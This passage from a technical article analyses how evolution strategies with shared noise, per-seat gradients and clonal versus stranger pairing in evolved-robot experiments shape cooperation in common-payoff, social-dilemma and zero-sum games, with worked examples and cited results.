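To prove this, suppose one seat could raise the common payoff by switching to some action $a$. Let every seat switch to $a$ with a tiny probability $\varepsilon$. Usually no seat switches, and when a switch does happen, it is almost always by a single seat, because two seats switch at once with a probability of order $\varepsilon^2$. A single switch raises the common payoff, whichever seat makes it. The small shared change therefore also raises the payoff, so the original policy was not the best one nearby.

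The prisoner's dilemma shows why the payoff has to be common. When both seats cooperate, a seat would gain 2 by defecting alone (5 instead of 3) and lose 3 if only the other seat defected (0 instead of 3). A small shift towards defection in the shared policy makes these two outcomes equally likely, so each seat's payoff changes at a rate of 2 − 3 = −1 per unit of defection probability. Mutual cooperation is therefore the best shared policy, even though a single seat would gain by defecting.

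Emmons and colleagues show that if no payoff differs from an amount common to all players by more than $\varepsilon$, a lone deviator can gain at most $2\varepsilon$. In the prisoner's dilemma, individual payoffs differ from the pair's average by up to 2.5, so the bound is 5, while the true gain from deviating is 2. The bound is useful only when the differences are small.

The converse of the theorem is false. In another version of the taxi game, each group is large enough to need both taxis, and the payoff is 1 if the taxis go to the same place and 0 otherwise. The own-seat term is $2p - 1$, which is again zero at $p = 0.5$. Tossing coins is a Nash equilibrium because neither taxi can improve the result alone, but it is the worst shared policy, with a payoff of 0.5. Since a slope of zero may mark a minimum, the experimenter should also measure the slope slightly to either side.

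Even a true maximum may leave room for improvement if the seats can act differently. In the original taxi game, coin tosses earn 1.5, but sending one taxi home and the other to work would earn 2. Starting from coin tosses, neither taxi can raise the payoff alone, but if one changes its probability of going home to 0.6 and the other to 0.4, the payoff rises to 1.52. None of the slopes shows this gain, because it is the same when the taxis exchange roles, so it cancels within an antithetic pair. Emmons and colleagues prove that such a gain exists whenever the best shared policy is random, apart from certain degenerate games. In the random games they generated, with two to five players and two to five actions, between 36% and 60% had a random optimum. A network that observes which taxi it controls can avoid the problem by learning a different behaviour for each.

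### Social dilemmas

In a *social dilemma*, each player does better by not cooperating, but everyone does worse if nobody cooperates. The public goods game is a standard example. Suppose each of ten seats has 1 point and decides whether to contribute it to a common pot. The game triples the pot and divides it equally among all ten seats, including those that gave nothing. If one seat contributes with probability $x$ and the others with probability $y$, its expected payoff is

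$$J(x,y) = 1 - x + \frac{3(x + 9y)}{10} = 1 - 0.7x + 2.7y.$$

The own-seat term is −0.7, because a seat that contributes 1 point gets only 0.3 back. The copy term is +2.7, or 0.3 from each of the nine other seats, so the full derivative is +2. Per-seat training therefore ends with no contributions and a payoff of 1 each, while ES with shared noise ends with full contributions and a payoff of 3 each.

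The next table keeps the multiplier at 3 and varies the number of seats. The last column gives the perturbation correlation above which training increases contributions.

| Seats | Own-seat term | Copy term | Full derivative | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.50 | +1.50 | +2 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 0 | +2.00 | +2 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.40 | +2.40 | +2 | 0.17 |
| 10 | −0.70 | +2.70 | +2 | 0.26 |
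| 100 | −0.97 | +2.97 | +2 | 0.33 |

With two seats there is no dilemma, because a seat that contributes 1 point gets 1.5 back. As the group grows, a seat gets back less from its own contribution and less from each copy's, but there are more copies. The full derivative does not change, because everyone still gets 3 points back when everyone contributes 1. The gap between the two estimators grows with the number of seats and approaches 3.

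The copy term outweighs the cost when the policy fills at least four of the ten seats. If it fills $k$ seats and only those seats change, each has a slope of $0.3k - 1$, which is −0.1 for three seats and +0.2 for four.

Subtracting the group's average payoff has the opposite effect. Every seat receives the same share of the pot, so the share cancels out and only the cost of contributing remains. That cost lowers the contributor's payoff by 1 and the average of all $n$ seats by $1/n$. The slope is therefore $-1 + 1/n$, which is −0.5 with two seats and −0.9 with ten. This estimator would train the policy to stop contributing even with two seats, where a contributor gets back at least what it puts in.

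The signs also depend on the direction of the change. Measuring a change towards keeping the point would give +0.7, −2.7 and −2. A game is a social dilemma if the terms have opposite signs and the copy term is larger in magnitude.

In repeated games the own-seat term also depends on how the other seats currently react. Tit-for-tat is a Nash equilibrium of the indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma if players care enough about later rounds, and it lets both players cooperate. Yet Aghajohari and colleagues report that standard reinforcement learning agents, each trained on its own return, typically learn to always defect. This is probably because untrained policies hardly retaliate, so the own-seat term initially favours defection much as it does in a single round.

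A designer who controls the rewards can remove the conflict between the terms. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that rewarding social welfare turns the game into a common-payoff game. If each of the ten seats receives the group's average payoff, the own-seat term becomes +0.2 and the copy term +1.8. Both estimators then favour contributing, and the theorem about teams applies, but only to the new rewards. Under the original rewards, a seat would still gain by keeping its point.

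### Symmetric zero-sum games

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes such a game by a function $\phi(v, w)$, the result for a player with weights $v$ against one with weights $w$. Exchanging the players reverses the sign of the result, so $\phi(v,w) = -\phi(w,v)$. When both players have the same weights, $\phi(v,v) = -\phi(v,v)$, so the result is zero.

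ES with shared noise therefore has no signal, no matter how large the perturbation is. At chess with randomly assigned colours, a grandmaster and a beginner would both score zero on average against exact copies of themselves. Individual games still end in wins and losses, so the scores of different perturbations will differ by luck. If the scores are converted to ranks or z-scores, these chance differences are enough to make the weights drift at random. The policy then learns only from the part of the score that is not zero-sum, if there is one. With a small bonus for legal moves, for example, training would teach the policy to make legal moves but not to play better chess.

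In a footnote to *Solving Infinite-Player Games with Player-to-Strategy Networks*, Martin and Sandholm write that if two players in a zero-sum game shared parameters, the parameters "would not change at all", because the two players' gradients point in exactly opposite directions. This is correct for the full derivatives. One seat's payoff is always minus the other's, so the derivatives of the two payoffs with respect to the shared weights add up to zero.

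However, the footnote refers to a formula for the own-seat term, and in a symmetric game the two seats' own-seat terms are equal, so they don't cancel. Suppose the payoff is a player's own skill minus its opponent's. Each seat's own-seat term for skill is +1 and its copy term is −1. Adding the two full derivatives gives zero, but adding the two own-seat terms gives +2, so per-seat training increases skill. The footnote therefore describes what happens if a program applies the formula to a single set of weights without separating the seats. Martin and Sandholm's own method separates them by differentiating only one copy of the weights.

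ES can train a policy in a symmetric zero-sum game only if the opponent doesn't receive the same noise as the learner. The opponent can keep the unperturbed weights or receive independent noise, and in both cases ES estimates the own-seat term. The opponent can also be a fixed policy, such as an older checkpoint, but this works less well as the learner improves.

Balduzzi and colleagues explain this with the Elo model, which predicts chess results from the difference between two ratings. If the odds of winning are $k$ to 1, the slope of the probability of winning is proportional to $k/(k+1)^2$, which is 0.25 at even odds, 0.083 at 10 to 1 and 0.0098 at 100 to 1. At 100 to 1, the learner therefore has about 4% of the slope it would have against an equal opponent. Self-play avoids this by updating the opponent, which is taken from the learner's past versions or from a population, according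 to *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020).

A large own-seat term still doesn't guarantee progress. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a part that depends on skill and a cyclic part, in which every policy's wins and losses balance out. Their example of a purely cyclic game, the *disc game*, has policies that are points in a disc and the payoff

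$$\phi(v,w) = v_1w_2 - v_2w_1.$$

Rock, paper and scissors correspond to three evenly spaced points on a circle around the centre. When both players are at $v$, the own-seat term is $(v_2, -v_1)$, which is at right angles to $v$. Training moves the policy around the circle, and each version beats the one before it, but none is better overall. Because every step is straight, the policy also drifts slightly away from the centre, which is the equilibrium.

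*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes the same behaviour for single-network self-play in zero-sum games whose only equilibrium is random. The average of the policies over training converges, but the latest policy keeps circling, so reporting only the final checkpoint is an error. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, this is why self-play in games such as poker can produce policies that are easy to exploit. An experimenter who finds a steady own-seat slope at several checkpoints should therefore also test each checkpoint against the earlier ones.

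Another way to get a signal is to change the score. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* has a model propose strategies for both players and rewards it for how little either player could gain by deviating. Both roles then share a goal, so the reward no longer cancels. After training on payoff tables with two or three actions per player, the model's best of four answers came close to an equilibrium on 37% of unseen tables with five actions, up from 2%. The three training runs ranged from 14% to 58%.

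### Zero-sum games with distinct roles

If the seats have different roles, a policy's payoff against its copy can differ from zero, and shared noise does produce a signal. But scoring only the first seat also rewards the policy for losing on purpose in the second, as with the chess network scored only as White.

Take a simplified point of tennis. The first seat serves and the second returns. The network serves hard with probability $s$ and, when returning, runs for the ball with probability $r$. Let the server win the point with probability $0.7 + 0.2s - 0.4r$. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the server's expected payoff is

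$$0.4 + 0.4s - 0.8r,$$

and the returner's is minus that.

| Noise and score | Slope in $s$ | Slope in $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shared noise, server's payoff | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| Shared noise, average of both payoffs | 0 | 0 |
| Noise in one seat at a time, that seat's payoff | +0.4 | +0.8 |

With shared noise and the server's payoff, training makes the network serve harder, but it also makes it, twice as quickly, stop running for the ball. From $s = r = 0.5$, the server's payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and two thirds of this gain comes from worse returning. Against a competent opponent that always serves hard and always runs, the network's average payoff over the two roles falls from −0.3 to −0.4. If a single weight improved both serving and returning at these rates, its slope would be 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, so training would make the network worse at both.

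Averaging over the two roles removes the incentive to lose, but also the signal. Perturbing the policy in one role at a time and scoring it by that role's payoff gives the right sign for both skills.

Li and colleagues note that most games favour the player who moves first, so a high payoff in the first seat is not enough to diagnose this fault. A better test is to play each role separately against a fixed opponent. In the tennis example, the result as server improves from −0.2 to 0, but the result as returner drops from −0.4 to −0.8.

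### Where training comes to rest

ES with shared noise climbs $J(x,x)$, so it searches for the best outcome in which all seats play alike. In 1983 Douglas Hofstadter proposed that ideally rational players of a symmetric game should also choose this outcome, an idea he called *superrationality*. Each player would realise that the others, reasoning equally well, must reach the same conclusion, and would therefore compare only the outcomes in which everyone does the same. *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games* (Fourny, 2017) defines the superrational outcome as the one with the highest payoff among those in which all players pick the same strategy.

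A per-seat gradient can only settle where no single seat gains by a small change. In the simple games below, these points are Nash equilibria. The first three games come from Fourny:

- **Prisoner's dilemma:** mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection 1 each. A lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0.
- **Chicken:** two drivers head towards each other. They get 2 each if both swerve and 0 each if neither does. If only one swerves, it gets 1 and the other gets 3.
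- **Choosing a meal:** two people get 2 each if both choose pizza, 1 each if both choose sushi and nothing if they choose differently.

| Game | Per-seat gradient | ES with shared noise | Superrational choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | defect, payoff 1 | cooperate, payoff 2 | cooperate, payoff 2 |
| Chicken | swerve half the time, payoff 1.5 | always swerve, payoff 2 | always swerve, payoff 2 |
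| Choosing a meal | pizza or sushi, depending on the start | pizza or sushi, depending on the start | pizza, payoff 2 |
| Taxis | toss a coin, payoff 1.5 | toss a coin, payoff 1.5 | same trip for both, payoff 1 |

In the last two rows, ES and superrationality give different results. In the meal game, the full derivative is $6x - 2$, where $x$ is the probability of choosing pizza. ES follows only the local slope, so a policy that starts below ⅓ ends at sushi. Hofstadter's players instead compare all the shared outcomes. In the taxi game, Fourny's definition leaves out random choices, so the best the players can do is take the same trip. ES adjusts probabilities, so it finds the coin toss. Allowing superrational players to randomise would remove this difference.

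The resemblance to superrationality is only in the outcome. Superrational players cooperate because of a belief about how others reason, whereas under ES the seats play alike because the training program gives them the same weights. The network may not represent its copies at all, so cooperation after such training is not evidence that it reasons superrationally.

### Policies that meet outsiders

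A policy that does well against its copies may do badly against other policies. In the public goods game with ten seats, full contribution earns everyone 3. If an outsider takes one seat and keeps its point, the outsider gets 3.7 and the nine contributors get 2.7 each. A per-seat gradient would have trained the policy not to contribute, so an outsider could not exploit it.

Whether this is a fault depends on who will fill the seats. If the policy will always fill all of them, it needs no protection from outsiders. If outsiders will take part, the training games should include them. Suppose a policy for the original one-shot prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, meets its own copy in a fraction $q$ of its games and a constant defector in the rest. The slope of its average payoff is

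$$q(3 - 2x) - (1 - q).$$

The policy ends up never cooperating if $q$ is ¼ or less and always cooperating if $q$ is at least ½. At $q = 0.4$, it cooperates 75% of the time. It has to compromise because it can't tell a copy from a defector before it moves.

In a repeated game the policy can respond to what the other player does. The method of Aghajohari and colleagues produces such policies in the Coin Game by combining training against an approximate best response with joint self-play. Against an agent that always defects, one that always cooperates gets −0.31 and theirs gets −0.11, so retaliation limits the loss but does not eliminate it. They also tested their agent against a search program that chooses its moves to maximize its own return. The program cooperated throughout, which suggests that it could not do better by exploiting the agent.

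POLA, an earlier method that anticipates a few of the opponent's learning steps, retaliated more strongly and got −0.03 against the constant defector. But its agents earned only 0.23 against themselves, compared with 0.33 for the newer method, and the search program earned more by defecting against them than it would have by cooperating fully. Strong retaliation against defectors was therefore not enough to make cooperation the best reply, and it did not indicate that copies would cooperate with each other. These results come from two-player games and a few training runs per method, and Aghajohari and colleagues consider the extension to more players non-trivial.

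## Evolved robots paired with clones or with strangers

In the games so far, a payoff formula alone showed whether selection on one seat's payoff favours helping the copies. Experiments with evolved robots test the same prediction on neural networks that have to steer and find food before they can help anyone. These networks evolve through a *genetic algorithm*, which stores each network's weights as a string of bits called a *genome* or *genotype*. The algorithm scores each genome by its robot's performance, gives high scorers more offspring and flips a few bits at random in each offspring.

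The experimenter chooses each robot's partners during scoring. In clonal pairing, the partners have the same genome as the robot, including any new mutation, so selection acts on the own-seat term and the copy term together. In aclonal pairing, the partners are other members of the population, as in a tournament between perturbed policies, so selection acts only on the own-seat term.

### Foragers that can free each other

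*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (André and Nolfi, 2016) simulates pairs of robots foraging in a one-square-metre area. A robot eats by driving over a piece of food, and a new piece appears elsewhere. Occasionally a robot gets stuck and turns from green to blue. It comes free by itself after 2,000 time steps on average, or after 400 if its partner moves to within 1 cm and stays there. The partner loses foraging time while it waits.

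Robots get stuck about once every 2,000 steps of free movement, so a robot that never gets help can forage only half the time. If a partner were always beside it when it needed help, it could forage five sixths of the time.

A robot's fitness was the number of food pieces it ate, not counting its partner's, in five evaluations of 20,000 steps each. In one condition the partner was always a clone, and in the other it was a random other member of the population of 100. Because a robot could not be its own partner in the second condition, the tournament formula gives a correlation of −1/99, which is close enough to zero to ignore. Ten populations in each condition started from random weights and evolved for 500 generations.

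André and Nolfi measured helping by placing a robot near food and a stuck partner 100 times, then computing a helping rate from how often and how quickly it freed the partner. A robot can free its partner by accident if it stops in the right place, so they repeated the test with an invisible partner. The table gives the average rates for the best robot of each population.

| Partners during evolution | Stuck partner visible | Stuck partner invisible |
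|---|---|---|
| Clones | 0.151 | 0.039 |
| Strangers | 0.006 | 0.042 |

With an invisible partner, both kinds of robot helped at about the same rate, so the difference in the other column comes from how they reacted to seeing a stuck partner. Robots that evolved with clones helped almost four times as often as expected by chance. They typically foraged until they saw a blue robot, then stopped and freed it. Robots that evolved with strangers helped about a seventh as often as expected by chance, so they were actively avoiding their partners. André and Nolfi explain that robots often struggle to get away after hitting something immobile. The low rate therefore reflects the risk of collisions as well as the time lost by helping, but both are losses to the robot itself, so they belong to the own-seat term.

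This is the clearest evidence among the robot experiments that selection on an individual score can produce robots that help their copies. Nobody rewarded the robots for helping, and the two conditions differed only in whether the partner was a clone or a stranger.

#### The size of the two effects

André and Nolfi also used artificial selection to breed a Selfish genotype, which almost never helps, and a Helper genotype, which always does. They then measured the average amount of food each ate with each kind of partner, over 1,000 interactions per pairing.

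| | Partner is Selfish | Partner is Helper |
|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | 152 | 205 |
| **Helper** | 132 | 198 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, and they can serve as a measurement with one very large step, from the Selfish genome to the Helper genome. Starting from two Selfish robots, a robot loses 20 if it alone becomes a Helper, gains 53 if only its partner does, and gains 46 if both do. The separate effects add up to 33, which is 13 less than the joint effect, so the check on the sum fails. It fails because helping lowers a robot's payoff by 20 when its partner is Selfish but by only 7 when its partner is a Helper (205 − 198), probably because a Helper that gets free can help in return.

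The small remaining disadvantage of helping was still enough to eliminate it among strangers. André and Nolfi started ten populations with the Helper genotype and let them evolve with random partners for 1,000 generations. Helping declined rapidly in all ten. A lone Selfish robot among Helpers eats only about 3.5% more than they do, but its descendants take over, and once all the robots are Selfish, each eats 152 instead of 198.

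Robots in another ten populations met clones half of the time and random partners otherwise for 1,000 generations, then met only random partners for another 1,000. Given the payoffs, helping should spread in the first phase. A rare Helper would average (198 + 132)/2 = 165, compared with 152 for the Selfish majority, and a rare Selfish robot among Helpers would average 178.5, compared with 198. By this calculation, a rare Helper has the advantage if it meets its clone in more than 30% of its evaluations.

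André and Nolfi ran these populations to test a different idea, proposed by Robert Axelrod and W. D. Hamilton. If only some partners are relatives, an animal could treat received help as a sign of kinship and help only those who help it. Such conditional helping did not evolve. Differences in helping did not persist within a population, so a robot could not tell from a partner's help whether that partner was a clone. The result therefore concerns recognition of relatives and doesn't test the 30% threshold.

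#### Helping in return for help

Robots could in principle also learn to help strangers because the strangers return the help. This benefit would come through the partner's reactions, so it would belong to the own-seat term. To make reciprocity possible, André and Nolfi gave each robot a memory neuron that recorded how often its current partner had taken opportunities to help. In ten populations where robots were paired with strangers, the helping rate was still very low after 2,000 generations and did not depend on the memory.

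André and Nolfi used artificial selection to breed a Reciprocator, a robot that helped only partners who had helped it. According to the measured payoffs, Reciprocators do better than Selfish robots once they make up more than 27% of a population. When André and Nolfi kept inserting about one Reciprocator per generation, reciprocity persisted in all 15 runs.

Evolution did not find reciprocation because the intermediate steps produced worse robots. The researchers bred 62 reciprocating genotypes to be as similar as possible to the Selfish one, and even the closest differed from it at 15 places in the network. Half-developed reciprocators lost food by following their partner around or colliding with it, and there were no other reciprocators to return their help. But with clones, a mutation that makes a robot help slightly more also makes its partner help slightly more, so it can improve fitness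 at once. This matters for gradient methods too, because they also depend on small improvements.

### Groups with a chosen relatedness

Clones and strangers are the two ends of a range of relatedness, which is roughly the chance that two group members are clones. Waibel and colleagues tested five levels of relatedness by varying the make-up of groups of eight robots.

| Members of a group | Relatedness |
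|---|---|
| Eight random individuals | 0 |
| Three clones of A, three of B, two of C | 0.25 |
| Six clones of A, one B, one C | 0.54 |
| Seven clones of A, one B | 0.75 |
| Eight clones of A | 1 |

The simulated robots had to find food items and push them to a white wall. One output of the network decided whether a robot kept a delivered item or shared it. If it kept the item, it received $c$ points. If it shared the item, it received nothing and each of the other seven robots received $b/7$. Suppose that every robot delivers $m$ items, that one of them shares a fraction $x$ of its items, and that the others share a fraction $y$. The robot's payoff is then

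$$J(x,y) = m\,\big[c\,(1-x) + b\,y\big].$$

The own-seat term is $-mc$ and the copy term is $mb$, so the rule $A + \rho B > 0$, with relatedness in place of $\rho$, predicts that sharing spreads when relatedness exceeds $c/b$. Waibel and colleagues call each robot's score its inclusive fitness, but, as in the foraging experiment, the score counts only the points the robot itself received and gives no credit for what it gave away.

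The experiment combined the five levels of relatedness with five values of $c/b$ and evolved 20 populations for each combination, 500 in all. Every population had 200 groups and evolved for 500 generations. The lowest value of $c/b$ was 0.01 rather than zero, because at zero unrelated robots would have gained nothing from keeping food, and selection would not have favored collecting it.

Sharing spread in every combination with relatedness above $c/b$ and almost disappeared in every combination below it. When relatedness equalled $c/b$, selection pushed sharing neither up nor down, so the average level stayed near its starting value of one half while individual populations drifted apart. Their standardised variance was 0.204, compared with 0.018 above the threshold and 0.015 below it. These results are more convincing than a plain contrast between clones and strangers because they also confirm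 how much weight the copy term has in selection.

The agreement held even though mutations often had large effects. In two of the combinations, Waibel and colleagues flipped a single bit of medium importance in thousands of evolved genomes. More than 40% of these flips changed the robot's foraging performance by over a quarter. In almost 60% of cases, a mutation's effect depended on another mutation elsewhere in the genome. They conclude that Hamilton's rule can work well even without the weak selection that its derivations usually assume.

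This is less surprising for sharing itself, because the payoff formula is linear in $x$ and $y$, and the rule is exact for variation of any size when payoffs are linear. The experiment shows that the rule holds even when the relation between weights and behaviour is complicated. Because the researchers made the payoffs additive, it can't show whether the rule also holds when the relation between behaviour and payoff is curved, as in the hunting game.

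The result also depended on how the algorithm selected parents. After each generation, it picked them from the whole population and distributed their offspring over new groups. If each group had instead supplied a fixed number of offspring, its members would have competed only with each other. Sharing would then have lowered a robot's score relative to its rivals, for the same reason that GRPO's group average penalises contributions to a public good.

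### Identical and mixed teams

A designer who wants robots to cooperate can also reward the whole team. *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation* (Waibel, Keller and Floreano, 2009) compared these options in teams of ten robots. Each team consisted of either clones or different individuals, and selection used either each robot's own score or the team's total. When teams of different individuals were selected by their total score, the algorithm picked successful teams and then took random members as parents.

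All four methods had to solve three tasks:

- **Individual foraging:** the arena held six small tokens. One robot could push a token to the target area, and it received 1 point for doing so.
- **Cooperative foraging:** the arena held four large tokens, which needed at least two robots each. Every delivered token gave 1 point to each of the ten team members, including those that had not helped.
- **Costly cooperation:** the arena held all ten tokens, with the same rewards. A robot that spent its time on a large token received no more for it than its idle teammates did, and it could have used the time to collect small tokens.

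The two terms predict much of what happened. Let $A$ be the own-seat term, $B$ the copy term and $J$ a robot's average score. The algorithm chose parents in proportion to their scores, so the strength of selection depends on the relative change in score that a mutation causes. For clones, this is $(A+B)/J$ per unit of mutation, whether the algorithm uses the robot's own score or the team total, because the total and its slope are both ten times as large as for a single robot. In a mixed team, only one robot has the mutation. The relative change in its own score is $A/J$. The team total changes by $A+B$, as the proof about the group's total payoff showed, so the relative change in the total is only $(A+B)/(10J)$.

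In individual foraging, the copy term is small as long as there are enough tokens for everyone, and in cooperative foraging, the common payoff makes $B = 9A$. The middle columns give the resulting strength of selection in units of $A/J$. The last column gives the kind of token that the evolved teams collected a larger proportion of in the third task.

| Team, and score used for selection | Individual foraging | Cooperative foraging | Costly cooperation |
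|---|---|---|---|
| Clones, own score | 1 | 10 | large tokens |
| Clones, team total | 1 | 10 | large tokens |
| Mixed, own score | 1 | 1 | small tokens |
| Mixed, team total | 0.1 | 1 | large tokens |

Each method evolved 20 populations of 100 teams per task, for 300 generations. On individual foraging, mixed teams selected by individual score did best, the two kinds of clone team came next, and mixed teams selected by team total did worst. The best method led because its populations each contained 1,000 different genomes, compared with 100 in a population of clone teams. When Waibel and colleagues gave the methods equal numbers of genomes and of evaluations per genome, the first three methods performed alike and mixed teams selected by team total were still the worst, in line with the table.

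On cooperative foraging, clone teams scored up to 70% higher than mixed teams. Individual and team selection gave no significantly different results for either kind of team. This again fits the calculated strengths, which are the same under both selection methods for each kind of team.

Clone teams also scored best in the third task, and were no less cooperative when selected by individual score than by team total. Mixed teams selected by individual score collected most of the small tokens and very few of the large ones. Mixed teams selected by team total concentrated on large tokens, as the clones did, even though their members were unrelated. Scoring one mutant by its effect on the whole team thus included the copy term here too, but it was a poor search method because a genome's score depended partly on how good its teammates were.

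In a further experiment, each large token gave 5 points to each of the two robots that moved it and nothing to the others for the first 300 generations. Mixed teams selected by individual score evolved to collect mostly large tokens. Each large token then again gave 1 point to every team member, and by generation 500 the robots had shifted to small tokens and their average score had fallen. All of them ended up with less even though selection had favoured higher scores in every generation, just as training on the own-seat term lowers both payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma.

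Mixed teams still performed worse than clones when each carrier earned 5 points and both kinds of team had equal numbers of genomes and evaluations. Waibel and colleagues suggest that mixed teams faced a harder search. A robot in a mixed team has to coordinate with nine different partners that change every generation, while a clone only has to coordinate with robots like itself. But the copy term was also still present. A robot that helps move a large token earns 5 points for itself and 5 for the other carrier, so a mutation that makes robots better carriers benefits each robot in a team of clones about twice as much as it benefits a lone mutant in a mixed team. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

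*Conditions for the Emergence of Communication* used the same four combinations for robots that could signal to each other, and Waibel and colleagues report that its results support the same recommendations. They consider clone teams the safe choice when a task has no specialised roles and the designer doesn't know how much cooperation it will require.

### The dispute over training identical teams

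A separate dispute concerns specialised roles. Suppose a designer wants a team of robots with identical controllers to divide the work among themselves once they start. It seems natural to evaluate each controller with copies of itself, since it will work with copies later.

Quinn (2001), in *A comparison of approaches to the evolution of homogeneous multi-robot teams*, compared evaluating each controller in a team of its clones with evaluating it in a team of different individuals. Contrary to his expectation, the teams of different individuals gave significantly better results. Quinn, Smith and colleagues (2003), in *Evolving controllers for a homogeneous system of physical robots*, later extended the task from two simulated robots to three. The robots start in random positions and have to travel one metre as a group without colliding or losing contact. They have only infrared sensors,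 which detect another robot up to 30 cm away but don't show whether it is near or merely facing them. One robot may have to lead and the others follow, although their controllers are identical.

Tuci and Trianni questioned the advantage of pairing robots with strangers rather than clones. In *On the Evolution of Homogeneous Multi-robot Teams* (2012), the two approaches performed equally well on a task with different roles. In their second comparison, *On the evolution of homogeneous two-robot teams* (2014), clones did better. Tuci and Trianni concluded that details of the task, including how the experimenter computes the score, influence evolution more than the relatedness of the team members does.

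The copy term does little to explain these conflicting results. In the 2003 task, all robots share a single team score, so the own-seat term and the copy term have the same sign, and both approaches favour the same small changes. The two approaches differ in how easily evolution can find a controller that can play either role.

A simplified game with two robots shows how each approach can have an advantage. The team succeeds if exactly one robot leads and the other follows. If half of the robots in a population always lead and half always follow, a robot with a random partner succeeds half of the time, so selection can improve how well leaders lead and followers follow. A robot paired with its clone always fails because both lead or both follow, so a mutation that improves its leading or following has no effect on its score.

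A mutant leader might give way 20% of the time when its partner also leads. With random partners, its success rate rises from 50% to 60%. With clones, it rises from zero to 32%, the probability that exactly one of the two gives way. Clonal evaluation therefore rewards the ability to divide the roles much more strongly, while evaluation with strangers makes the roles themselves easier to learn. Which effect matters more depends on whether the roles or their allocation is harder to learn.

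Evaluation with strangers can also produce a population of specialists that may score well together, even though a team of copies of any one of them would fail. Clonal evaluation reveals this immediately. The number of different genomes also matters. In the individual foraging task, it accounted for the whole advantage of mixed teams.

The disagreement is a reason not to infer the copy term from final performance. One kind of pairing may produce better robots because of the direction of selection, its strength, the variety of genomes or the difficulty of the search. Quinn and colleagues still used clonal teams in 2003, evaluating three identical copies, despite the earlier advantage of different partners.

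### From genetic algorithms to ES gradients

Genetic algorithms and ES both move the weights according to how the weights covary with the score, and in both methods that covariance includes the copy term only if the partners share the same change in weights. ES with shared noise should therefore also favour helping in games like André and Nolfi's, while ES with noise in only one seat should favour avoiding the partner.

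This is an inference, because none of these experiments used ES or measured a slope. They compared populations after hundreds of generations, and several differences between the methods affect the outcome of such a process.

Mutations are larger and less regular than the usual noise in ES. André and Nolfi stored 182 weights in eight bits each and flipped each bit with 1% probability, or about 15 flips per offspring. Flipping the leading bit moves a weight by half its range. As with the rare mutants in the prisoner's dilemma, thresholds from a genetic algorithm are therefore reliable for ES only if the payoffs are nearly additive, as they were in the 2011 experiment on sharing. In the foraging game, where helping reduces the helper's payoff by 20 or 7 depending on the partner, the threshold can shift with the step size.

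Populations can also contain several types at once. André and Nolfi simulated competition between Selfish robots, Helpers and Reciprocators, using the robots' measured payoffs. A population of 10,000 settled into a stable mixture with a majority of Reciprocators, while a population of 100 alternated between cooperation and selfishness. ES keeps only one set of weights after each update, so it can't preserve such a mixture. It also can't rely on one lucky mutant taking over. If the first steps towards reciprocity lower the score, as they did for the robots, ES with noise in one seat will probably move away from reciprocity.

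How an algorithm uses the scores can also matter. Selecting only the best individuals could favour a genome whose clones include one high scorer and several low scorers, even if its average is low. Waibel and colleagues checked this in their 2009 tasks by letting only the top 30% reproduce, and found no significant difference between individual and team selection in clone teams. This is reassuring for ES programs that replace scores with ranks, but these tasks may not have offered a strategy that raises the best clone's score while lowering the average.

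The most obvious difference is size. The robots' networks had 32 to 182 weights, so populations of 100 to 1,600 genomes could explore a fair share of the possible directions. A network with billions of weights and 30 perturbations gives a much noisier estimate, although the expected weight on the copy term stays the same. A large network might also learn to tell copies from strangers and help only the copies, which André and Nolfi's robots never did.

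The results on team performance are the least likely to carry over to ES. Even among small robots, whether clones or strangers made the better team depended on the task. The difference seems to have come from the search process, which ES replaces. The direction of selection on helping is more likely to carry over, and a small experiment could test this by measuring the slopes at André and Nolfi's Selfish network in the direction of the Helper's weights. If the result from evolution holds for ES, the own-seat term should be negative, and the copy term and the full derivative should be positive.

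## Checking population-trained systems and language models

In the robot experiments, pairing a robot with clones or with strangers decided whether helping evolved. Designers of larger systems make the same choice, often without discussing it, because several training procedures run at once and each has its own way of filling the seats. Four questions bring the choice to light:

1. What does the procedure vary: the network's weights, a prompt, a network that computes rewards, or settings such as the learning rate?
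2. Does one variant fill several seats of the same evaluation?
3. Whose payoff becomes the variant's score?
4. Where do the other players come from?

If one variant fills several seats, its score includes the copy term. If it fills one seat and the others hold frozen or unrelated players, a score based on its own payoff contains only the own-seat term. A system that trains weights by reinforcement learning and selects settings by evolution needs a separate check for each procedure.

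### Atari players against their unperturbed parent

*A coevolutionary approach to deep multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Klijn and Eiben, 2021) adapted the evolution strategies of Salimans and colleagues to eight two-player Atari games. In each generation, 200 perturbed versions of the current network played against recent unperturbed parents. The reported experiments used only one parent, the current network. The players swapped seats for a second game, and each perturbed player's score was its own result.

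Each variant of the weights played Pong in one seat against a frozen opponent, which measures the own-seat term. Using the same noise in both seats would have given no signal, because Pong is zero-sum.

After 200 million game frames, ES scored higher against a random player than the published scores for Ape-X DQN, a conventional deep learning method, in three of the eight games. It was close behind in Pong (17.6 versus 20.5) and far behind in Boxing (0.7 versus 80).

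Some of the trained players reached stalemates that looked like truces. In Pong, both players could stop at the same height and let the ball bounce between them. In Boxing and Combat Tank, neither player moved. A copy term can't explain these stalemates, because the scoring gave a variant no credit for restraint in its copies. Klijn and Eiben attribute them to the rarity of rewards. In Combat Tank, a player has to steer towards its opponent, drive into range, aim and fire before it scores, and a small change to the weights rarely produces that whole sequence. Larger noise ended most of the stalemates, but not those in Boxing and Combat Tank.

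In Joust, the choice of opponent could have affected behaviour more. Two random players each average about 3,950 points, so one player's gain is not simply the other's loss. If a change in the weights helped both players score, this design would have missed half its benefit.

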